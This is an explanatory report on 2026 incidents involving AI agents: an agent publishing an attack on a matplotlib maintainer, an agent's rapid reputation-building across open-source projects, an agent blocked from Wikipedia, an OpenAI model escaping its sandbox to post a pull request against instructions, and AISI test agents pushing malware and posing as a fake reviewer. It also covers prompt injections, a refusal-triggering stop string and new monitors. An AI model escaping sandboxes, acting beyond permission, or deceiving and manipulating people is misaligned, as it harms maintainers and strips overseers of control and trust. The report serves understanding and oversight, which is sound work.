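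- **The agent acted autonomously (75%).** It wrote the article without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. In one variant, the operator had written a combative persona file and an attack was a foreseeable result. In the other, the agent had gradually rewritten the file itself. Shambaugh does not split the 75% and thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two.
- **The operator directed it (20%).** They told the agent to write the article, or saw it happening and approved.
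- **A person was posing as an agent (5%).** Someone wrote the article by hand or produced it in an ordinary chat session.

These numbers are one person's judgement and are not calculated from anything. But he published the evidence behind each number, so readers can check how well it supports them. Evidence, however striking, favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first.

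### Evidence that there was an agent

The best evidence against a person posing as an agent is the account's activity on GitHub. After Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet and a method, which Shambaugh used to collect fuller data. The account had been active for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch, according to Shambaugh, and the original pull request and the apology also fell within it.

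One person could not have kept this up by hand. A team working in shifts could have, but it is hard to believe that one did so over a minor change to a plotting library. Shambaugh also tried plotting the account's activity by time of day, but learned little because the account was often replying to other people, and the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

The agent researched and wrote its article in about half an hour and published a second post of similar length soon afterwards, which supports the same conclusion. The writing style is weaker evidence. Shambaugh notes the article's dashes, bold type, lists and even tone, all very different from the misspelled, wandering prose of the operator's statement. The operator therefore probably did not type the article, but a human posing as an agent could have pasted in text from a chatbot, which would look the same.

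In favour of this hypothesis, Shambaugh cites the novelty of the attack and the Tsinghua estimate of how much Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots. He adds that it is unclear whether the estimate counts people who only prompted an agent. The estimate also concerns a different site, where posing as a bot was part of the entertainment. Given the activity record, even 5% may be too high.

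### Evidence on whether the operator ordered the article

The same 59 hours are weak evidence of whether the agent was autonomous or directed, because typing "write a post about him" takes a few seconds and the agent would have worked through the night either way. Shambaugh acknowledges in a Casualty Actuarial Society interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the article took only an hour or two, and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the 59 hours, though clearly not all of them. He still finds the operator's account of being hands-off "more probable than not".

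An agent writes just as fast under orders as on its own, so the speed of the article isn't evidence of autonomy. The article's invented details suggest that nobody checked it before publication, but a person could have ordered it without checking it.

Other evidence does favour autonomy, though each piece has a weakness:

- The persona file makes an unprompted attack more plausible. However, it comes from the operator, who had an interest in showing that they had not given the order. The agent's post with nearly the same text is not independent confirmation, because the operator could publish on that blog as well.
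- The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident. The same comment named the operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on it. It also mentioned advice to work things out with maintainers and not to "waste tokens arguing", whereas the operator recalled only the remark about being more professional.
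- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh considers inconsistent with trolling. But an operator who had ordered the article in a moment of annoyance could have backed down after seeing the reaction.
- Shambaugh says the article stayed up after the apology, and he takes this as a sign that no operator was present. The Register reported that it soon disappeared from the blog, so this point is uncertain.
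- There was little reason to expect the article to attract attention. This counts against a publicity stunt, but not against an irritated operator.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog, posting as snickerbockers, suggested another reason to believe that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh's comment closing the pull request had cited the agent's website as evidence that it was an AI, so a new post there was an obvious way to respond. The agent also had standing orders to blog, so an article about a closed pull request was closer to its routine than it seemed, though a personal attack went further than the orders required.

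The evidence for a directed attack is no stronger. The operator stayed anonymous, waited six days and gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology, but a careless operator would have had the same reasons to hide. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN within one or two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, so it was possible to make money from the attention. Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no link to the agent, which fits the timing, because by then anyone could see that the name was attracting attention.

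Odds of 75 to 20 make autonomy nearly four times as likely as direction. Little evidence separates the two, so most of that gap depends on how much one believes the operator and how likely one thinks an agent with this file would be to attack someone unprompted. A reader who gave the operator's word no weight could reasonably put the odds much closer to even.

### The sceptics

Outside observers have worded their conclusions with varying care. Willison wrote on 12 February that the agent was "autonomous enough" to answer the closure with a link to its article. That wording describes what happened without ruling out that someone told the agent to do it. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) lists the case under a title in which the agent "allegedly" published the post. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on the security writer Schneier's short note *Malicious AI* (2026), argued more bluntly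 that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Another reader of Shambaugh's blog, Évelyne, argued in more detail that the operator may have prompted the article. She found it too different in tone and concerns from the agent's other posts, and imagined an operator who was playing the agent as a character. Such an operator would have taken the refusal personally, since it was based on what the character was, and could have produced an angry reply with a single prompt. She also doubted that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, would write such an article for her unprompted, because she had seen it lose track of much simpler stories.

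The article does differ in tone from most of Rathbun's posts, which read like work logs, but the closure had also given the agent something new to write about. Her experience with Claude is limited evidence because the operator used several models, and the public record does not establish which one wrote the article.

A third reader, posting as ag, questioned another part of Shambaugh's reasoning. Shambaugh had said that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack through their own websites, whereas this agent had not refused. Ag replied that an operator would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, not a manipulative hit piece, and that a model would be more likely to comply with that request. If ag is right, the operator could have got the article with a harmless-looking request that gave safety filters no obvious reason to block it.

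Shambaugh considers the exact degree of autonomy interesting for safety researchers but unimportant to everyone else, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace whether or not a person directed the agent. This is largely true for the person attacked. Ag objected that who did it matters a great deal, because the uncertainty lets people pass off deliberate behaviour as a software error. It also matters for prevention, because having a person approve each post would stop an article that the agent came up with alone, but not one that the operator wanted published.

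### Tests and missing records

No published experiment appears to have tested how an agent with Rathbun's persona file responds to a similar rejection. The closest is a case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which tested whether OpenClaw agents would spread damaging claims about people. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, presented a made-up emergency with defamatory claims about a named person, and told Ash to spread the message. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but its account there was already suspended. Within minutes, several recipients had written to one of the people involved to ask about the message.

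The experiment shows that an agent may circulate an attack because someone it takes for its owner asks it to. This supports the possibility that a person directed the matplotlib article, since both the order and the false claims in the experiment came from a person. It does not show that an agent would research and attack a reviewer in response to a closed pull request alone.

A proper test would give the agent the same file, tools and blogging instructions, then a copy of Shambaugh's closing comment, with no message from an operator. Researchers would repeat it many times with different models and count how often the agent published an attack. They could then restore OpenClaw's default file, or remove only "Don't stand down", to see which lines affected the result. They would need a clean copy of the thread, because readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's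 pages with prompt injections and a string of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. Some of them thought this explained why chatbots stopped when Shambaugh asked them to investigate the case.

Such a test would show how readily an agent attacks someone unprompted, but not what happened on 11 February. The most useful record of that day's events is the log of the session in which the agent wrote the article. It should show whether a timer or a message started the session, what the operator had sent, and which commands the agent ran. OpenClaw keeps its data on the user's machine without a central server, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, so the operator may hold the only complete copy of the log and could have altered it.

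Records held by other companies would be harder to fake. A model receives its instructions and the recent conversation with each request, so the company that ran the model during that half hour would have received the persona file and any relevant message from the operator. It is not publicly known whether the company kept them. The messaging service the operator used might have the time of each message. Finding out who wrote "Don't stand down" would require dated earlier versions of SOUL.md. OpenClaw's guide recommends keeping versions of the file if a user wants a stable personality.

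Shambaugh had asked for that history before the operator came forward. He had also asked anyone claiming to be the agent's operator to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The operator's statement came with a single version of the file and no logs. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. He asked GitHub to leave the account online as a public record, but it shows only what the agent did on the site, not the messages its operator sent.

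## Two other agents from 2026: one contributing across many projects, one banned from Wikipedia

MJ Rathbun became known for a single rejected change, and its operator remained anonymous. Kai Gritun, another agent active on GitHub in February 2026, got code into 22 projects with no reported disputes. A third agent, Tom, wrote for Wikipedia until volunteer editors blocked it in March. Tom's operator then answered a reporter's questions under his own name.

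### Kai Gritun's first two weeks

Nolan Lawson maintains PouchDB, a database written in JavaScript. In February 2026 he received an email from "Kai Gritun", who claimed to be "an autonomous AI agent" with at least six pull requests merged into OpenClaw. The sender offered to work on open issues in PouchDB or Lawson's other projects, and was happy to start small "to prove quality".

Lawson also works for Socket, a security company for software developers, which then ran a background check on the sender. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the GitHub account was created on 1 February and had already opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories (a repository holds one project's files), leading to 23 commits in 22 projects. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* says the account opened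 them within two weeks, or a little over seven a day. Both outlets took their figures from Socket, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Four of the projects are well known to JavaScript and cloud developers:

- Nx, a development tool
- the Unicorn plugin for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for likely mistakes
- Clack, which helps developers build command-line programs
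- workers-sdk, the company Cloudflare's kit for writing programs that run on its network

CSO Online describes these as places where the agent's commits had succeeded or were still under consideration, so some of the four may not have accepted its code.

The agent opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, so at least 87 of the repositories received exactly one. It had 23 commits in 22 projects, so no project took more than two. The commit total appears to conflict with the email's claim of six or more merged pull requests at OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers may have recorded the agent's changes in a way that Socket did not count, or the agent may have inflated its record. A maintainer who received the email would have had to check OpenClaw's history to find out.

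If each commit came from a separate pull request, projects had accepted about 22% of the agent's proposals when Socket counted. The final share may have been higher, since some were still waiting for review. The agent had sent maintainers about 80 other proposals within two weeks.

### What the maintainers knew

Kai Gritun's GitHub profile did not identify it as an AI agent. Lawson learned that it was one only from the email. Maintainers who saw only the profile and the pull request could easily have mistaken Kai Gritun for a person.

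The account also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw, which may explain why the agent was so open in its email. An agent that gets code merged is a good demonstration of the service for possible customers, but maintainers may close a pull request because it came from an agent, as happened at matplotlib. Still, nobody has shown that the operator deliberately left the agent off the profile. People often fill in little on a new profile, and many projects had no rule about agents to prompt a disclosure.

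Lawson's employer responded with a public warning. CSO Online quotes none of the maintainers who had accepted the code, and does not report that any of them removed it. The agent's work had passed human review, and Socket conceded that "from a purely technical standpoint, open source got improvements". That lends some support to Rathbun's slogan, "Judge the code, not the coder". But nobody knows how many of the 22 projects would have accepted the changes if they had known who or what was offering them. A project that wants a person to answer for each change could not apply that rule if it thought the agent was human.

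### Trust earned by many small contributions

Socket calls the agent's behaviour "reputation farming", which means producing a lot of activity to look trustworthy. Maintainers can rarely find out much about a stranger, so they look at the person's past work. A merged change in a well-known project suggests that another careful reviewer has already judged the contributor's work to be good.

An attacker can exploit this habit, as happened in 2024 with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used in many Linux systems. A contributor called Jia Tan spent years building a reputation there, then added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software. Someone discovered it by accident. The time this took helped protect projects, because few attackers can wait that long. If an agent can build a respectable record in two weeks, an attacker could create several such identities at once and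 lose little when one is exposed.

Socket has shown that an agent can quickly get changes merged, but not that it can quickly become a trusted member of a project. Jia Tan, to whom Socket compares Kai Gritun, became trusted by working on one project for a long time, whereas Kai Gritun had one or two commits in each of many projects. No published evidence suggests that any of those projects gave it the power to approve changes. Maintainers also need time to get to know a contributor, and an agent that writes faster does not necessarily shorten that time.

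The account did gain a list of respected projects to show to the next maintainer, and the email to Lawson used past merges this way. A reader might take 22 projects as 22 endorsements of the contributor, but each project had judged only one or two changes.

Eugene Neelou, head of AI security at the security company Wallarm, told CSO Online that automated reputation-building shifts the danger from the code to "the governance process around it", meaning how a project decides whom to trust and what to accept. He wants projects to record where each change came from and enforce their rules automatically, rather than ban AI contributors. Neelou leads an industry project on securing agents, so he has an interest in this answer. Such records could have shown the 22 projects that they were dealing with an agent, but even accurate records don't show what a contributor plans to do later.

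Nothing published shows that Kai Gritun or its operator planned an attack. Socket found no malicious activity, but argued that the agent's instructions were "almost beside the point", since anyone who gains trust quickly can turn it into "influence or revenue".

The simpler explanation is that the agent was trying to make money. The account was selling a service, and human freelancers also do free work to build a portfolio. TechNadu says the agent emailed maintainers to find paid work and offered services related to cryptocurrency, although the part of Lawson's email that CSO Online quotes does not mention payment. An attacker trying to pass as a person would also have had little reason to tell a security company's employee that it was an AI.

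Socket is right that good intentions now would not rule out misuse later. An operator can change an agent's instructions or sell the account, and a buyer would keep its record of merged work. It is also uncertain how autonomous Kai Gritun was, because the public evidence is mostly the agent's description of itself in an email that was partly an advertisement.

### Why Wikipedia is comparable

Like open-source projects, Wikipedia depends on strangers' work. Volunteers check contributions, discuss them in public and agree on the rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, told Gizmodo that editorial policy is up to the volunteers (*AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*, 2026). Each article and each account has a talk page, where editors ask questions and settle disputes much as maintainers do in a pull request thread. Every edit stays in a public history.

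Wikipedia differs from open-source projects in two ways that matter for agents. Most Wikipedia edits, unlike pull requests, appear immediately and volunteers check them afterwards, so readers can see an agent's mistake before anyone has reviewed it. But Wikipedia already had an approval process for bots, programs that edit automatically, so Tom's operator had a place to ask permission before the agent made its first edit.

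### How Tom came to be blocked

The fullest timeline is in *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. Its author used Claude to help analyse the long talk pages, but says that all the editorial judgements are his own.

The account TomWikiAssist started editing in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future, and one on Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. The agent ran on an Anthropic model. The Wikipedian considered the Long Bets article a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert one.

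Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed it first. The agent soon confirmed it was an AI built with Claude and OpenClaw. It also added a notice to its user page promising to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its work.

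One editor then posted the string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, which people also used against Rathbun. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot.

On 20 March, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Gadget Review reports that the vote was 40 to 2. Editors may still use a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing and to help with translations. Tom was blocked about two weeks before the new rule, but press coverage in late March tended to tell the two stories together, which can give the impression that Tom was blocked under that rule. The Wikipedian notes that an existing rule prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch, so Tom's articles were not allowed even before the vote.

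Because the block was about approval, the editors did not need to show that Tom's edits were bad. Tom insisted that they were "cited and accurate", which may be true. Checking would have meant comparing each claim with its source, work that an approval process spares volunteers when they do not know what a bot will do.

The case still exposed a gap in the rules. In a discussion that had begun in mid-February, some editors argued that the rule on "bot-like editing" covered AI agents. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, so a rule aimed at speed and volume might not cover it. The Wikipedian says Tom kept to a human pace, although Tom later admitted to "editing at scale".

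### The complaint against the editors

Wikipedia usually lets a blocked account keep writing on its own talk page. Less than a week after the block, the editor who had blocked Tom asked there what the agent had been for. Tom replied at length the next day and gave its operator's full name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, but it was unclear whether the name was correct, or who would be responsible if a program broke the rule. The Wikipedian says nobody had asked for the name, while the agent's blog complains that editors wanted to know who was behind it.

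Another editor posted the stop string again, and this time it did not work. The agent responded with a section headed partly "Conduct concerns", which cited three of Wikipedia's rules:

| Rule | The agent's complaint | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Civility | The editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for robots. | The word is rude, but it is unclear whether the rule protects software. |
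| Harassment | The stop string was "targeted interference" with a contributor's part in the discussion. | It was certainly targeted interference. The complaint takes for granted that a blocked, unapproved bot has a contributor's rights. |
| No personal attacks | Asking who operated it was an attack on a private individual. | Weak. The agent had already published the name itself. |

Because of the block, Tom could not take this to the noticeboard where administrators handle such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so for it. An administrator removed its access to the talk page instead.

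Accounts differ on the stop string. Gizmodo reports that it failed, while The Wikipedian reports that it worked once and failed once. The editor named in the complaint searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, someone had worked on keeping the agent responsive after Wikipedia blocked it. The agent may have made the change itself, if it had access to its own code.

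### What Tom wrote elsewhere

On 12 March the agent Tom, blogging as clawtom, published *The Interrogation* (2026). Tom called the block "fair", because it had not applied for approval, and objected mainly to the questions that followed. The editor Chaotic Enby had asked whether the operator directed the edits. Tom answered that "Bryan set a direction and I made the specific choices", and argued that Wikipedia had no role for a contributor that worked this way.

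The agent also said such questions were about its "agency" and not about policy. But editors deciding whether to lift a block need to know who can change an agent's behaviour, and a promise to check sources means little if nobody can say who will check them. The bot approval process would also have been a sensible place to discuss what role an account like Tom's should have.

The post is much milder than Rathbun's article about Shambaugh, but it also leaves out something important. The Wikipedian points out that the post presents the editors as hostile without mentioning that the agent had filed a complaint against one of them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the post's closing lines, "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," but the post doesn't say what happened just before the page went silent.

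According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, Tom wrote in another post that it had found a "motivated reasoning failure mode" in how it had handled Wikipedia's policies. Motivated reasoning means looking for arguments that support what one already wants to do. The agent also used Moltbook to warn other agents about the stop string. Wikipedia editor Benedikt Kristinsson told reporters that the blog posts helped with "threat modeling", or working out how a rogue agent might behave.

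### What the operator said

Tom's operator is Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. He told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought Tom could do "a decent job of adding it". Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he told Tom to contribute to articles it found interesting. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, says that after the first few edits he let the agent work independently and no longer followed everything it did.

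His account therefore agrees with Tom's on who chose the articles. It also makes the promise on the user page look empty, because Jacobs had stopped checking closely, which left readers depending on the same program to write and verify the text.

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the stop string and to the editors' attempts to identify him. His wish for privacy is understandable, but his agent had published his name. The editors also had a practical reason to look for a person, since arguing with the agent had settled nothing.

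Jacobs also said he "might have suggested" that Tom write about its experience. Gizmodo concluded from this that the agent was performing "personhood at the behest of its owner". That conclusion is too strong, because Jacobs was not certain he had made the suggestion, and suggesting a topic does not determine what the agent writes about it. His remark was also about the writing that followed, so it does not explain the complaint on the talk page. But it shows how easily an operator's passing comment can lead to a post that readers take for the agent's own idea.

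Wikipedia's editors could decide what to do without knowing how much Jacobs had steered the agent. One editor argued that they should respond the same way to an agent and to a person pretending to be one, and that anyone in the discussion could probably build an agent that edited undetected. Another, Ilyas Lebleu, said the editors had been "pretty lucky with this one operating in the open".

The next suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind, was less open. On 19 March, editors reported it for making AI-generated changes to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. According to The Wikipedian, it stopped without argument and editors blocked it. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation announced in October that it had found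 unapproved edits by AI agents on pages that general readers do not see. The Foundation believes OpenAI operated the agents.

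## Agents run by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute that acted on real projects

MJ Rathbun's and Tom's operators were individuals who supervised their agents only loosely. In 2026, two professional operators with much better records disclosed that their agents had acted on public projects without permission. OpenAI reported in July that an internal model had posted its work to GitHub, although its instructions limited it to a private channel. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent had invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

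### OpenAI's model and the NanoGPT speedrun

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some staff were trying out internally. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each step slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. OpenAI's model found a better schedule, called PowerCool, for shrinking those adjustments towards the end of training, and this schedule improved the result significantly.

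The model then had conflicting instructions about where to report this. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, while the benchmark's rules ask participants to open a pull request. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside sites, and then opened pull request 287 in the public repository. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they had to get out of the sandbox.

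In the matplotlib case, the operator wanted contributions that the project did not want. This project invited submissions and the work was good, but OpenAI, the operator, had not agreed to the pull request. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already read it. Six successive world records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was evaluating, set one of those records using the discovery and credited the source. The leak did little harm because it contained a training technique. Closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a password or a customer's data.

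OpenAI does not quote the model's reasoning about pull request 287, or say whether the pull request identified its author as an AI. It does describe the model's reasoning in another task, where the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and wrote openly that it was working around a security scanner. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Forgetting instructions could explain why the model chose GitHub over Slack, but it less easily explains why the model kept trying for an hour after the sandbox had stopped it.

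After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and made it easier for users to see what was happening in a session. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something unacceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. In the case of pull request 287, the monitor would have had up to an hour to intervene before anything became public.

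OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it describes all the missed actions as low-severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It timed out before taking effect, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI then restored limited access under monitoring and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

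### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so that it can warn of dangers before the models reach the public. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It isolated the agents from its own systems but gave them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block requests for help with cyberattacks.

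In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that AISI had not intended. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, and the rest follows from AISI's totals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
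| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. AISI says that most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier run had not left an account behind.

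AISI had also made the task harder by mistakenly giving the agent the old range's instructions in some runs on the new one. In those runs, the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task by the intended route. But some agents went beyond the test even with the correct instructions.

### The pull request to myNetwork

In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent found myNetwork, a small open-source network scanner, and wrongly assumed it was connected to the test. The agent used the account miraholt31 to open a pull request that was supposed to fix a crash but contained hidden malicious code. It wrote that it had done "a quick self-review" and believed the change was ready to merge.

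The first objection came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, rather than from the maintainer. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects that would strengthen his CV, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026). He read the pull request and warned on the project's page that it contained "a hidden malware dropper", code that installs harmful software.

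The agent responded by editing its pull request to look harmless and denying the accusation. Willison quotes parts of the exchange from AISI's technical report, including the agent's claim that "nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything". That may have been true of the edited version, so anyone who looked only at the current code could have concluded that Demir was wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent also said the malicious code was accidentally left over from private testing, which amounts to admitting that it had been there.

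The agent running the first account then used a second one to pose as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who used the program. This account wrote that she had reviewed the code herself and saw no malware, and the first account thanked her for "the independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated.

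Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in his own isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his conclusion, and stood by the warning. According to AISI's diagram of the incident, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment. If he had used his everyday machine, the agent might have reached his files. He only learned that he had been arguing with an AI when AISI contacted him. He said he had thought it was a human "because it was clearly lying to me".

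Less is known about the maintainer, whom Reuters could not reach. The record does show what arrived from strangers within a day and a half:

- a pull request with repeated requests to merge it
- a public dispute in which two apparent users said the code was safe and one said it was malware
- emails from invented people, some with malicious downloads
- a bug report on another of the maintainer's projects, myPhotos, with hidden instructions meant for an AI coding assistant

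The maintainer closed the pull request "for security reasons" and confirmed that it contained a malicious dropper. AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code but omits that a student who happened to read the pull request had caught it first. This makes the outcome less reassuring, because few small projects have someone besides the maintainer who happens to read their open pull requests at the right time. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

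*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Demir had posted the public warning, so the agent was probably addressing him. Like Rathbun, the agent treated an objection to its code as unfair, but Rathbun had argued under its own name.

GitHub suspended the fake accounts and confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. It also helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI says it found no evidence of real-world harm. The experiment still took up time and caused worry for Demir and the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part.

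### What the settings imply for ordinary use

The 8% comes from tests in which AISI gave its agents a hacking task, removed the filters and used a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, so it does not measure the chance that an ordinary coding agent will attack a project. AISI says that the tested configurations are not commercially available, that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and that it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

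However, some of the conditions are common. An OpenClaw agent also has internet access and a goal, and often nobody approves its individual actions. Cyber classifiers are built to recognise attacks, so they would be more likely to stop the malicious code than a friendly comment from Lena Brandt, which on its own contains nothing technical to block. An agent with a harmless but unwanted patch could also invent supporters, and the project's maintainer could not cite malware as a reason to refuse it.

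Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the recorded session from a point before the attack and let different models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems in other companies' models in simulated versions of the test, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

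### What the logs established

Even careful readers of the matplotlib article could not tell whether a person had asked for it. AISI could answer the same question in the myNetwork case because it had the agent's instructions and a record of each action. AISI reports that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone.

| Question | MJ Rathbun | OpenAI's model | AISI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the operator told it? | One undated persona file and the operator's recollections | To post only to Slack, in OpenAI's paraphrase | The exact prompt is public |
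| Which model produced the post? | Unknown; the operator used several | An unnamed internal model | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Did a person order the action? | Disputed | No, according to OpenAI | No, according to AISI |
| Is its reasoning public? | Only what it chose to blog | Not for the pull request | In part, as summaries |
| What else did it do? | Only its public activity is known | OpenAI gives selected examples | AISI reviewed all 122 runs |

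AISI published its prompt, which also lets outsiders dispute its account. Schneier read the prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI concedes that it had not told the models to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people, so "unsanctioned" means outside what AISI intended, not explicitly prohibited. OpenAI says its model went against an explicit instruction, but readers cannot check this because OpenAI did not publish the prompt.

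With a full transcript, researchers can also replay an incident with one thing changed, which nobody can do for the matplotlib article. Infobae reports that Anthropic edited the agent's notes to warn that real people could be harmed. When the warning came before the attack, Mythos 5 went ahead in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Maintainers can protest only after the agent has submitted something, but an operator can instruct it beforehand, when an instruction is much more likely to work.

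Logs are weaker evidence of what an agent believed than of what it did. Digital Health Insights points out that AISI saw only summaries of the agent's reasoning, not the model's raw output. In those summaries, the agent went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation, and at one point concluded that it was probably on the real internet and carried on. Even a complete record might not show what the agent believed. In the simulated versions, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

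The public usually gets much less information than this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. A hobbyist running OpenClaw has no duty to publish anything, and has good reason to withhold any private messages or passwords the logs may contain. They could still remove those details and give an affected maintainer the prompt and the relevant session log.

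AISI's agents began acting on real targets on 25 July. Although AISI kept logs, its staff did not notice until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent's action as it happens.

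## How often agents' pull requests are accepted, and why they fail

MJ Rathbun, Kai Gritun and the agents run by OpenAI and AISI became known because of unusual events, so they are a poor guide to how agents' pull requests normally fare. Researchers who studied thousands of these pull requests found that projects merge most of them, often within hours. But in most of those cases, the account that opened the pull request also merged it, which an outsider's agent doesn't have permission to do.

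### Acceptance rates

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 that the same developers had sent to the same 157 projects without it. The projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others, in both cases after a median of little more than an hour. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. The researchers found the agent's pull requests by searching GitHub between 24 February and 30 April 2025, in projects with at least 10 stars, for the note "Generated with Claude Code", which the agent leaves in its pull requests.

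Because the same developers submitted pull requests with and without the agent, the seven-point gap is a reasonable estimate of how much a developer's acceptance rate falls when using it. The gap is less useful for predicting how a newcomer would do. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 of the agent's pull requests because they could not find enough matching ones by the same author, which probably removed many people who had seldom contributed before.

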